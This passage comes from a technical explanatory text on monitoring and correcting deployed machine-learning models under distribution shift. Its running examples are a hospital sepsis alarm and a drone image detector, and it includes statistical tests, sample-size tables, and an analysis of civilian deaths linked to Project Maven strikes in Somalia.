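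Flags on single images were much weaker in an experiment meant to reflect drone use. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one and from 97.5% to 88.2% on the other. On the harder collection, six methods for flagging unfamiliar images had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. An analyst would soon ignore such a flag, and acting on it would be wasteful because the network classified most of the unfamiliar images correctly.

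Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images did better than single-image tests, and generally improved as the window grew. One test related to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the shift reliably with 16 images, while another method needed many more. Almansour and Tonguz timed the calculations but not the wait for enough images. At one image a second, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers almost 1.3 kilometres before it has collected 64. The single-image methods took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on a server's graphics processor, but would take longer on a small drone's computer.

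### Harm that inputs cannot reveal

All these monitors use the inputs or numbers calculated from them. In an invented example, an opponent replaces most of its launchers with perfect dummies between March and April. A detector searches 1,000 images each month.

| Month | Images that appear to show a launcher | Marks by the detector | Average confidence | Real launchers among the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
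| March | 100 | 100 | 95% | 90 |
| April | 100 | 100 | 95% | 20 |

The images are alike in both months and only their meaning has changed, so no test on the inputs, outputs or confidence can distinguish April from March. The same happens in a hospital when a vaccine lowers the risk of death for patients whose recorded data look the same as before. Larger windows and better statistics do not help, because the data contain no trace of the change. Many real events, such as the pandemic, also change the inputs in ways a monitor could detect, but an opponent can try to avoid causing such changes.

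In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, PPV fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without labels reliably detected the drop. To catch such changes, the deployer needs tests on labelled outcomes or information from outside the data, such as notice that the laboratory is about to change its troponin test or a report that scouts have found a store of inflatable launchers.

### A minimum set of monitors

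A short list of monitors is more useful than a long one that nobody reads. The list below is for the two invented systems in the specimen statement of operating conditions, and it assumes the detector is mounted on a drone with little computing power.

| | Sepsis alarm | Image detector on a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | Hide the score if the patient is outside the operating conditions or if a vital sign is missing, older than four hours or physically impossible | Show "not valid here" if the camera, height, region or light is outside the operating conditions |
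| Frequent check | Each day: share of patients with no score, and average delay of laboratory results | Every 64 images: average brightness, sharpness and confidence, and number of marks |
| Slower check | Each week: number of alarms, average predicted risk, and one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each patient's first score | After each flight: old-versus-new classifier at the base, on a random sample of images |
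| Reference | Silent trial, then also the same month of the previous year | Test flights in the same region and season |
| News from outside the data | Laboratory, pharmacy and record-system staff report changes before they happen | Intelligence staff report new decoys, camouflage and equipment |
| Kept for labelling | Random patients, including some without an alarm | Random images, including some without a mark |

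The deployer can set the limits from the reference period. In the earlier silent trial, a threshold of 30 produced 5.4 alarms a day, or about 38 a week. If alarms occur independently, the weekly count should almost always stay within three standard deviations of the average, which is between 20 and 56. The three weekly and two daily measures amount to 17 checks a week. If every measure has limits this wide, the hospital should expect one to cross its limits by chance about once every five months. Real counts usually vary more than this because outbreaks bring in many sick patients at once, so the hospital should widen the limits if the silent trial shows this extra variation.

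The drone's computer needs to store only a few running averages and update them with each image. MMD and the old-versus-new classifier can run overnight at the base. If the drone's computer cannot run every check, it should run those on height, camera and region first, because they need no machine learning and work from the first image. The hospital should start by measuring the share of missing and late data, which it can do the same day. Missing and late data accompanied worse calibration in Kopanitsa's study.

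## Monitoring once outcomes are known

Outcomes can reveal changes that do not appear in the inputs. The deployer should group outcomes by the date of the prediction and wait until follow-up for that period is complete. A hospital may record sepsis on a patient's second day but confirm its absence only at discharge, so sepsis will look more common than it is in a month with incomplete follow-up.

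Calculating positive predictive value requires outcomes only for patients who triggered an alarm. Sensitivity also depends on the cases the model missed, so measuring it means checking patients without an alarm for sepsis.

To check calibration, the hospital compares the number of cases with the sum of the predicted risks. Suppose that one month's risks add up to 24 cases and 15 occur. Chance alone would make the count vary with a standard deviation of about five (the square root of 24), so a gap of nine isn't alarming. If the same thing happens three months running, there are 45 cases against a predicted 72. That gap is more than three standard deviations, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The hospital should repeat the comparison within bands of risk, because overestimates for some patients can cancel out underestimates for others.

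### Separate tests for the data and for performance

In their position paper, Dolin and colleagues argue that a deployer should test two hypotheses separately:

Data: p_old = p_new

Performance: M_old − M_new ≤ τ

Here p is the distribution of the data, M is a measure such as sensitivity, and τ is the largest fall in M the hospital will accept, chosen on clinical grounds. With enough patients, a hospital will reject the data hypothesis over a trivial difference, whereas the performance hypothesis allows a fall of up to τ. A hospital that retrained its model after every detected change in the data would sometimes replace a model that still worked. At the pathology site, for example, the images had changed greatly but the AUROC rose.

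Dolin and colleagues also want each test to have a stated error rate, which the occasional manual checks now common in hospitals lack. They prefer such tests to a model that keeps learning from new cases, because that kind of model needs a steady supply of labels and leaves no fixed version to audit. Bayesian change-point methods, another alternative, estimate when something changed but not which patients the change affected.

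A model's average performance can stay steady while it worsens for one group. An additional test can detect this by labelling each prediction right or wrong and checking whether the joint distribution of inputs and correctness has changed. It could reveal, for example, that errors have shifted towards dialysis patients, though it needs more labelled cases than a test of the average.

The separation is sound, but the proposed procedure tests performance only after another test has found a change in the data. If the data test detects 70% of harmful changes and the performance test detects 80%, and their misses are independent, the procedure detects only 56%. A hospital that already has outcomes should test performance on a fixed schedule, whatever the data test finds.

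The other weakness is that passing the performance test doesn't show that performance has held up, although Dolin and colleagues describe the test as useful for demonstrating sustained performance. The test assumes that performance is acceptable unless the data show otherwise, so a hospital with few cases will nearly always pass. If a model that should catch 80% of septic patients catches 13 of 20, the shortfall is not significant at the 5% level. To demonstrate sustained performance, the hospital has to assume that performance has fallen and try to disprove it. If the model really does catch 80% of septic patients, the hospital needs about 119 of them to have an 80% chance of showing that it catches more than 70%.

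### How many cases it takes to detect a fall

Suppose that a hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ = 0.80 to p₁ = 0.70. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of noticing a real fall. The number of septic patients needed is

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)² ≈ 137

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. If 2% of patients have sepsis, the hospital needs outcomes for about 6,850 patients. The table applies the same formula to falls of other sizes and to a small hospital with 40 septic patients a year, four of whom belong to some group of interest.

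| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Septic patients needed | All patients, at 2% prevalence | Time at the small hospital | Time for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 528 | 26,400 | 13 years | 132 years |
| 70% | 137 | 6,850 | 3.4 years | 34 years |
| 60% | 36 | 1,800 | 11 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 17 | 850 | 5 months | 4 years |

The small hospital can detect a collapse in performance within a year but not a moderate decline, and it can detect almost no changes within the group. It should report "too few cases to tell" instead of "no change found", and pool its cases with those of similar hospitals to detect smaller changes or changes within the group.

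Even these numbers are too favorable, because they were calculated as if the old sensitivity of 0.80 were known exactly. That assumption suits a test against a fixed minimum, which Dolin and colleagues also propose, but comparing two measured periods takes about 290 septic patients from each. If the baseline comes from a silent trial with 100 septic patients, it is so uncertain that no number of later cases will raise the power above about 70%.

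A drop in positive predictive value (PPV) takes less time to detect. For the hypothetical sepsis alarm, detecting a fall in PPV from 14% to 7% requires about 164 alarms, which would come from roughly 1,440 patients.

### Checking every month

The 137-case calculation assumes that the data are tested only once. Hospitals prefer to check every month, and each repeat of an ordinary test raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

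A control chart, like those in the Amsterdam blood-culture study, flags months with results outside the usual variation. If a larger hospital has 24 septic patients a month and its model's sensitivity is 0.80, the usual limit of three standard deviations lies at about 55%, so the chart raises an alarm when the model catches 13 or fewer of the 24. With sensitivity still at 0.80, that would happen by chance about once in 22 years. But if sensitivity falls to 0.70, the chart takes more than 13 months on average to raise an alarm, because it doesn't combine data from different months.

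A *CUSUM chart* (for cumulative sum) carries evidence over from one month to the next. Staff add three points for each septic patient the model misses, subtract one for each it catches, and never let the total go below zero. These points reflect how much more or less likely each result is at a sensitivity of 0.70 than at 0.80. A miss is 1.5 times as likely and a catch 0.875 times as likely, and the logarithms of those ratios are in a proportion of about 3 to −1. While sensitivity stays at 0.80, the points average −0.2 per septic patient, so the total stays low. If sensitivity falls to 0.70, they average +0.2 and the total tends to rise. With an alarm at 36 points, false alarms are again about 22 years apart, but the chart now detects the fall in about six months.

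Any CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm. To limit the chance of ever raising one, the hospital can keep a running product, known as an *e-value*. It starts at 1, and staff multiply it by 1.5 for each miss and by 0.875 for each catch. If sensitivity is 0.80, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the product does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the product has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if staff check it after every patient.

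If sensitivity is 0.70 from the start, the product reaches 20 after about 110 septic patients on average. If sensitivity falls only after a good first year, the fall would take about 370 patients to detect, because the product will have shrunk to a tiny fraction by then. The e-value is therefore suited to a fixed question, such as whether a new version meets its specification, and the CUSUM to indefinite monitoring.

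For a hospital that runs many monitors at once, Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false. With one of these methods, e-BH, a hospital with 20 monitors and a limit of 10% would need an e-value of at least 200 for one monitor to raise an alarm alone, but four monitors could raise alarms together if each had an e-value of at least 50.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, point out that control charts come from manufacturing, where data are far more uniform. The charts also can't use an outcome until it is known, so for slow outcomes they suggest charting an earlier one. A hospital whose model predicts 30-day survival could track how well it predicts five-day survival, and treat a decline as an early warning. This may miss a fault that affects only predictions of later deaths.

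### Reviewing a sample of charts

If the hospital's routine records are unreliable, a doctor has to read each chart. At 20 minutes a chart, 6,850 patients would take nearly 2,300 hours. Reading only a well-chosen random sample cuts that time by about two thirds.

The invented alarm would flag 781 of those 6,850 patients, including 110 with sepsis. The other 27 septic patients are among the 6,069 with no alarm. Suppose that 600 of the patients with no alarm, including 24 of the 27 missed cases, later went to intensive care or started antibiotics. The hospital reviews the charts of all 781 flagged patients, these 600, and a random 1,000 of the remaining 5,469. Each chart in the random sample counts as about 5.5 patients in the estimate. The review takes about 790 hours, and the standard error of the sensitivity estimate rises only from about 3.4 to about 4 percentage points.

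Cutting the random sample to 300 would save another 230 hours, but each chart would then represent 18 patients. One missed case in the sample would lower the estimated sensitivity from 82% to 72%. Leaving out the random sample altogether would hide any new kind of case that both the model and the doctors miss. The reviewers should not see the model's score, because it could influence their diagnosis.

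### When an alarm prevents the event it predicts

Even complete records can be misleading once staff act on the model. Suppose an alarm predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure that early treatment can prevent. Without treatment, 100 of 1,000 patients would go into shock. The alarm flags 80 of those 100 and 90 other patients, and treatment then prevents shock in half of the 80.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
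|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 130 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| PPV | 47% | 24% |

The model is as accurate as before and has spared 40 patients, but a control chart would indicate a failure. The preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. The simulation assumed that staff would treat a share of the flagged patients who had gone untreated in the original records, and that treatment would prevent a share of the recorded events. As both shares approached 100%, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. It fell below chance because almost all the remaining events were in patients with low scores. The team first presented these results in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical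 Prediction Models* (2025).

A harmful model can look better after release. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that uses predicted survival to decide who gets palliative radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so the centre stops treating them, although their tumours respond best to radiotherapy. As an invented example, suppose that 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones survive six months with treatment, but only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours survive without it. Ending treatment for the fast-growing group then leads to 20 more deaths, and it raises the AUROC of a model that simply ranks slow-growing tumours above fast-growing ones from 0.65 to 0.75.

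Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the simplified setting they analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after release is useless for treatment decisions, because its use cannot have changed anyone's outcome. Stable calibration is therefore reassuring when nobody acts on the model's output, as in a silent trial. If the model is meant to change treatment, however, stable calibration may mean that staff are ignoring the model's output.

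### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random share of patients, as in a silent trial, and measure accuracy on those patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this becomes hard to defend once the tool is part of standard care, because the patients without it may be at greater risk. It is also slow. If the hospital withholds 10% of outputs, it needs 68,500 patients instead of 6,850 to find 137 septic patients in the withheld group. The best time to withhold outputs is before anyone has shown that the alarm helps patients, because the ethical objection is weaker then.

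A hospital can instead track patients' health, such as deaths from sepsis, as a proxy for the model's accuracy. Health matters most to patients, but it depends on many things besides the model. Deaths may not fall if doctors distrust the alarm or have no effective treatment, and seasonal changes such as the end of winter may also affect the count. Using an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival, shortens the wait, but treatment still distorts the measure because it can prevent early deaths too.

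Some researchers propose adding treatment to the model as an input. But doctors treat the patients who look sickest, so in ordinary records treatment often goes with worse outcomes. A model trained on those records may predict a higher risk for a patient because of a treatment that is lowering the patient's actual risk. Ansari and colleagues warn that this widens the gap between predictions and outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials. Developers who lack trial data must adjust for every reason doctors had for treating one patient and not another.

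Ansari and colleagues' own method corrects the measured performance without changing the model. In the example above, staff treated 170 extra patients, which lowered their risk of shock by 23.5 percentage points on average and so prevented 40 cases. Adding these to the 40 cases recorded after alarms gives 80 out of 170, the true PPV of 47%.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered risk by 35 points, it would add back about 60 cases and report a PPV of 59%. The method worked well on a million simulated patients, but the simulated doctors never acted on signs missing from the records, such as a patient's grey skin. Real doctors act on such signs, and no test on the records can prove that an analyst has accounted for this. The method also requires one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for alarms that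 update every 15 minutes.

If the model influences care only through its alarms, patients without an alarm get the same care as before, so the alarms don't distort the share of them who go into shock. A rise in that share deserves investigation whatever happens to PPV, although the cause could be sicker patients rather than a less accurate model.

### What armed forces learn after a strike

A hospital usually knows whether its patient survived, but after an air strike the attacker may have only an image of rubble. If an army strikes 100 supposed launchers, confirms that 60 were launchers, finds that 10 were something else and cannot identify the other 30, the share of correct strikes is between 60% and 90%. Leaving out the unclear cases gives 86%, but this estimate is sound only if those cases resemble the clear ones. Sites that observers cannot reach may well differ from those they can.

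This figure reflects analysts' judgement as well as the software's performance. If the detector marked 300 objects and analysts dismissed 200 before the strikes, nobody checked those 200 on the ground. The strikes also provide no estimate of sensitivity.

Official counts of civilian deaths vary with the effort put into investigating them. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, found that the United States had acknowledged 3% of even the lowest estimates for the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, but over a third of alleged deaths for Mosul in Iraq. A comparison of official error rates for the two battles would mostly reflect differences in the investigations. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) reported that American announcements of strikes in Somalia no longer include casualty assessments and sometimes omit the location.

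A 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, shows that whether a detection counts as correct depends on the label. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's detection was correct if the label is "vehicle", but if the label is "enemy vehicle", the answer depends on whether the record keeper accepts Barakat's account or the military's.

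### The Airwars analysis of Somalia

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi's analysis in The Intercept, compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated from them by division.

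| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14% to a little over 20%, but this rise is only slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could explain it.

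Finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes, so the software may have contributed to the higher number of strikes. But the rules for strikes changed in the same year. The Intercept (2020) wrote that in March 2017 President Trump had reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Oladipo (2026) adds in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software.

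If the March date is right, the last nine months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after December would remove part of the overlap but leave few strikes to count. Experts also told The Intercept that the military might count more of the dead as combatants under the looser standards, which would change the official record. Airwars' independent count is less exposed to that problem.

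Distribution shift is a possible explanation. Bot Mutiny reports, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that the first models detected fewer than 30% of objects correctly in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. But shift is a less likely explanation in Somalia, because developers first trained Maven on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, so the terrain was less new to the models than most.

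Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. He acknowledges the other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the number of strikes that used AI is classified. He also writes, correctly, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. But a before-and-after count could not have revealed a reduction, because looser rules might have hidden it. These figures do not support Palantir's statement that the technology is critical to protecting civilians.

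To separate the software's effect from the policy's, an investigator would need to compare strikes that relied on Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not. Even that comparison could be biased if commanders used Maven for the harder targets. The Pentagon could make such a comparison possible by recording, for every strike, which model version contributed, whether a person had already found the target, and which rules applied.

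## Responding when performance falls

The cause of a monitoring alarm is seldom obvious from the alarm itself, and finding it can take weeks. The deployer should therefore limit the harm immediately, then work out what changed and choose a repair that addresses it.

### Containing the harm

The mildest response is to warn the people who use the output. A warning is enough when the change may be harmless, and it should tell staff what to do differently. A hospital's warning might read, "Since Tuesday, the alarm has lacked lactate results for four patients in ten. A low score does not rule out sepsis." *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of intervening, which are switching to a fallback and warning "downstream consumers" of the predictions. In a hospital, those consumers could include other programs, such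 as one that plans beds from the risk scores.

If the errors are confined to a group that the software can identify, the deployer can narrow the operating conditions, for example by hiding its scores for dialysis patients or its marks on images from one camera. The excluded cases then lose whatever help the model gave, and some groups may lose more than others. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts weeks of dangerously high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. With an added rule that withheld predictions for unfamiliar cases, 8.4% of patients from lower-income households lost more than a tenth of their weekly predictions, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income households.

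When nobody can tell which outputs are wrong, or when the system has met a stop criterion in the release plan, staff should return to the procedure they used before the system was introduced. The model can keep running with its output hidden, as in a silent trial, so that investigators can study new predictions and outcomes that the output has not influenced. Shutting the software down makes sense if the vendor offers no way to hide the output, or if the software acts on its own scores, for instance by ordering tests.

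Either way, clinicians miss the cases that only the model would have caught. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and nurses using the ordinary checklist find 60 of those 100 early. The table compares the hypothetical sepsis alarm as it first worked with a degraded version that catches fewer patients and raises more false alarms.

| Per 1,000 patients | Working alarm | Degraded alarm |
|---|---|---|
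| Septic patients found early by checklist alone | 60 | 60 |
| Septic patients found early by checklist or alarm | 88 | 70 |
| Alarms to assess | 170 | 300 |
| Nurses' time, at ten minutes an alarm | 28 hours | 50 hours |
| Time per extra septic patient found | 1 hour | 5 hours |

Switching off the degraded alarm would still mean losing ten early detections. Whether to do so depends on what the nurses would do with the 50 hours. The checklist may also work less well than it used to, because nurses who have relied on an alarm for three years may be out of practice and newer colleagues may never have used the checklist alone. The hospital should therefore have nurses practice using the checklist alone while the alarm still works.

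In defence, switching off a model can do more harm because people cannot look at everything. Suppose analysts have time to search a fifth of the images and find 90% of the launchers in them. If launchers are spread evenly, they find 18% of all launchers. The invented detector still found 40% after the opponent moved every launcher under netting, so switching it off would lose more than half of the detections. It is better to keep using it as an aid to the analysts, as with an undertested system in an urgent operation.

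The deployer should also review the outputs the system produced after performance fell but before anyone noticed. If a data feed failed on Tuesday and someone noticed on Saturday, a hospital that scores 40 patients a day has about 160 doubtful scores. Staff should reassess the patients with low scores who are still on the ward. After a similar failure, an armed force should re-search any area it declared clear during that period.

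### Telling a data fault from a changed population

Diagnosis starts with finding out whether the world changed or only the recorded data did, because the model's inputs can look the same in both cases. Leest and colleagues describe a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, users may really be listening less, and more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening logs and entered zero for them, even though they are no more likely to cancel than before. A hospital could have the same problem if its laboratory changed the format of patient numbers and the software entered a normal lactate for every patient it could not match, which would make those patients appear healthier than they are.

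Two existing methods estimate performance without current outcomes. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed, so it gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the recording changed, so it pairs new cases with old ones and reuses the old outcomes. Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in the streaming data and compared the estimated F1 score with the real one.

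| What really changed | Error if one assumes no change in F1 | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, assuming that the old score still applied would have been better than using these methods.

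Leest and colleagues separate the explanations by using records of how the software produced each input: whether a match succeeded, how old the data were, and which version of the software processed them. A deployer should read these logs before doing any statistics, since they may reveal the fault within minutes. To find out how much a fault matters, the method then recreates it on old cases with known outcomes:

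1. Take labelled cases from a period when the model worked well, such as the silent trial.
2. Damage their inputs in the way the fault does, and fill the gaps as the live software would.
3. Reweight the cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model and compare its output with the known outcomes. The result estimates current performance.
5. Repeat the test with the fault repaired. The difference is the gain to expect from the repair.

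To estimate the effect of the failed lactate match, the hospital could rerun the alarm on data from the 2,000 patients in its silent trial, where it caught 80% of septic patients. Suppose the hospital replaces lactate with a normal value in a random 40% of them and reweights for an older population, and sensitivity falls to 62%. With the original lactate values restored and the reweighting kept, sensitivity is 77%. Repairing the feed would then recover 15 percentage points. The remaining three points come from the change in patients and need a different remedy.

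Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, this method's estimate of the F1 score was off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. For a model of loan defaults, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

A twelve-week simulation of the streaming service shows that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its effect on performance. In week 6, matching failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have improved performance little. A changed table of payment types did more damage. In week 12, refreshing an out-of-date activity record would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for reasons that Leest and colleagues did not establish.

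All the faults were simulated, and the main experiments assumed that it was already known which ones had occurred. A hospital would first have to find them. The reweighting also assumes that similar patients still have similar outcomes, so the method cannot estimate the effect of concept shift. The evidence for the method comes from controlled experiments, and nobody has yet shown that it works in a live system. Its main lesson is to check the pipeline before attributing a drop in performance to changes in the patients, which takes little effort.

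### Matching the remedy to the cause

Once the deployer knows the likely cause, they can rule out some repairs. For example, retraining a model on damaged data teaches it the errors in that data.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Containment | Repair | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Failed matches, late or missing values; the original records are normal | Hide scores that depend on the broken input | Repair the feed and rescore the affected cases | Retraining on the damaged data |
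| Covariate shift | Errors cluster in new kinds of patient or terrain | Exclude those cases from the operating conditions | Label more of the new cases and retrain | Adjusting everyone's risk by the same amount |
| Prevalence shift | Alarm rate and PPV change; sensitivity and specificity hold | Tell staff what share of alarms is now correct | Correct the predicted risks and reset the alert threshold | Collecting more old records |
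| Concept shift | Similar inputs now lead to different outcomes | Return to the earlier procedure | Recalibrate if the ranking still holds; otherwise retrain on recent outcomes | Watching the inputs alone |
| Adapting opponent | Reports of new decoys or camouflage; more empty strikes | Confirm each mark; do not treat unmarked areas as empty | Label examples of the new trick, add other sensors, retest on old tricks | Retraining once and assuming that the opponent will stop adapting |

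Some causes fit two rows. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists changes in coding conventions, documentation and gene-sequencing platforms among the sources of drift. Such a change alters the record, as a data fault does, but the hospital may have made it deliberately and want to keep it. The hospital can then convert the new data to the old format or retrain the model on data in the new format. The Toronto team with the kidney ultrasound model did both in turn.

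### Correcting for a new prevalence

If the only change is that the outcome has become more or less common, the hospital can estimate the new prevalence from the alarm rate before it knows any outcomes. The alarm rate combines correct and false alarms:

alarm rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for the prevalence π gives

π = (alarm rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

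The invented sepsis alarm has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Where 10% of patients have sepsis, it flags 17% of them. If it now flags 11.4%, the estimated prevalence is

π = (0.114 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.02

The hospital can then correct each predicted risk by multiplying the patient's odds by the ratio of the new odds of sepsis to the old. For a predicted risk of 30%:

new odds = (0.30/0.70) × (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.079

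These odds correspond to a risk of about 7%.

After correcting the predicted risks, the hospital should also choose the alert threshold again. If the software raises an alarm at a predicted risk of 30% and the hospital keeps that threshold for the corrected risks, only patients with an old score of 70% or more will trigger it. Staff will see far fewer false alarms but will miss more septic patients.

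These calculations are valid only if the model's inputs have the same distribution as before among patients with sepsis and among those without, so that sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The formula gives an answer even when this is false. For example, if prevalence is 2% but a new laboratory method has lowered specificity from 0.90 to 0.88, the alarm rate is 13.4% and the formula estimates prevalence at 4.8%. Adjusting to that estimate changes a predicted risk of 30% to 16%, more than twice the adjusted risk at the true prevalence. A fall in sensitivity matters less when the condition is rare. If sensitivity dropped to 0.60 and specificity stayed at 0.90, the estimated prevalence would be 1.4%.

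Sampling error also makes the estimate imprecise. With 2,000 patients, an estimate of 2% has a 95% interval from about 0% to 4%, and with 20,000 the interval narrows to between 1.4% and 2.6%. Both intervals leave out the error in sensitivity and specificity. If specificity was measured in a silent trial with 1,900 patients without sepsis, its error alone adds about two percentage points either way. The method can therefore detect a fall from 10% to 2%, but not one from 3% to 2%.

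Two checks can reveal a false assumption. If the alarm rate falls clearly below 10%, the formula returns a negative prevalence, which is impossible. The hospital can also review 100 recent alarms. At a prevalence of 2%, about 14 should be correct, and the count would usually fall between 7 and 21. A count of 30 would mean that something other than prevalence has changed.

The correction cannot restore a lost ability to rank patients, because it leaves their order unchanged.

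### Recalibration

Once outcomes are available, the hospital can fit the adjustment to them. *Logistic recalibration* converts each predicted risk to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and fits two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept a raises or lowers all the risks, and the slope b makes them more or less extreme. In *intercept-only* recalibration, b stays at 1. The prevalence correction has the same form, with a about −1.7, but the hospital calculates a from the alarm rate. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review, recommends recalibration when a model still ranks patients well in a new setting but its predicted risks are inaccurate.

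*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated the chance that COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health in New York would survive 28 days. The researchers developed it on 7,346 patients and followed its performance on 25,677 later ones, up to spring 2022. Over that time, 28-day survival rose from 77% to 89%. After every 500 new patients, the researchers checked the model's calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average error exceeded three percentage points.

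| Update method | AUROC | Average calibration error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 11.9 |
| Intercept only | 0.753 | 2.1 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.755 | 1.6 |
| Refitting all the model's weights | 0.749 | 1.4 |

Without updates, the model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its survival estimates were about 12 points off. Survival had risen by almost exactly that much, which explains why changing a single number removed most of the error. Refitting all the weights improved calibration only slightly more and gave the lowest AUROC. Levy and colleagues chose logistic recalibration, partly because it needs fewer patients.

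How few cases are enough to correct the intercept depends mainly on how many of them have the rarer outcome. For a rare condition, the standard error of the intercept is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of patients who have the condition. With 100 septic patients, a hospital can therefore estimate the change in odds shared by all patients to within about 20%. The small hospital with 40 septic patients a year could make a rough intercept correction after one year, but little more.

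Recalibration, like any adjustment applied to the whole population, does not correct errors that differ between groups. If risk has fallen for vaccinated patients but not for others, and the model has no data on who is vaccinated, a single new intercept will overestimate risk for vaccinated patients and underestimate it for the rest, even if the average is right.

### Retraining, and attempts to make it unnecessary

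If the ranking has got worse, the developer has to change how the model uses its inputs. The simplest way is to retrain it on newer data, but recent records alone may be too few. Bilionis and colleagues divided data from 496 people under 20 with diabetes into six periods and compared four policies: never retraining the model, retraining it on all the data so far, retraining it on only the latest period, and retraining it on a random sample from all past periods that was about as large as one period.

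Retraining on all the data gave an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65, and retraining on the random sample did almost as well. Retraining on only the latest period gave 0.60 to 0.61, no better than leaving the model unchanged. The random sample had about as many cases as the latest period, so its wider range of data probably explains the difference. Recent data should help more when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed more than it seems to have here.

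Bilionis and colleagues also conclude that training on only the latest period consistently widened gaps between groups of patients. Their averages only partly support this. For instance, the gap in sensitivity between boys and girls was 13 percentage points with the latest period alone, the smallest gap under any of the four policies, and 21 points with no retraining.

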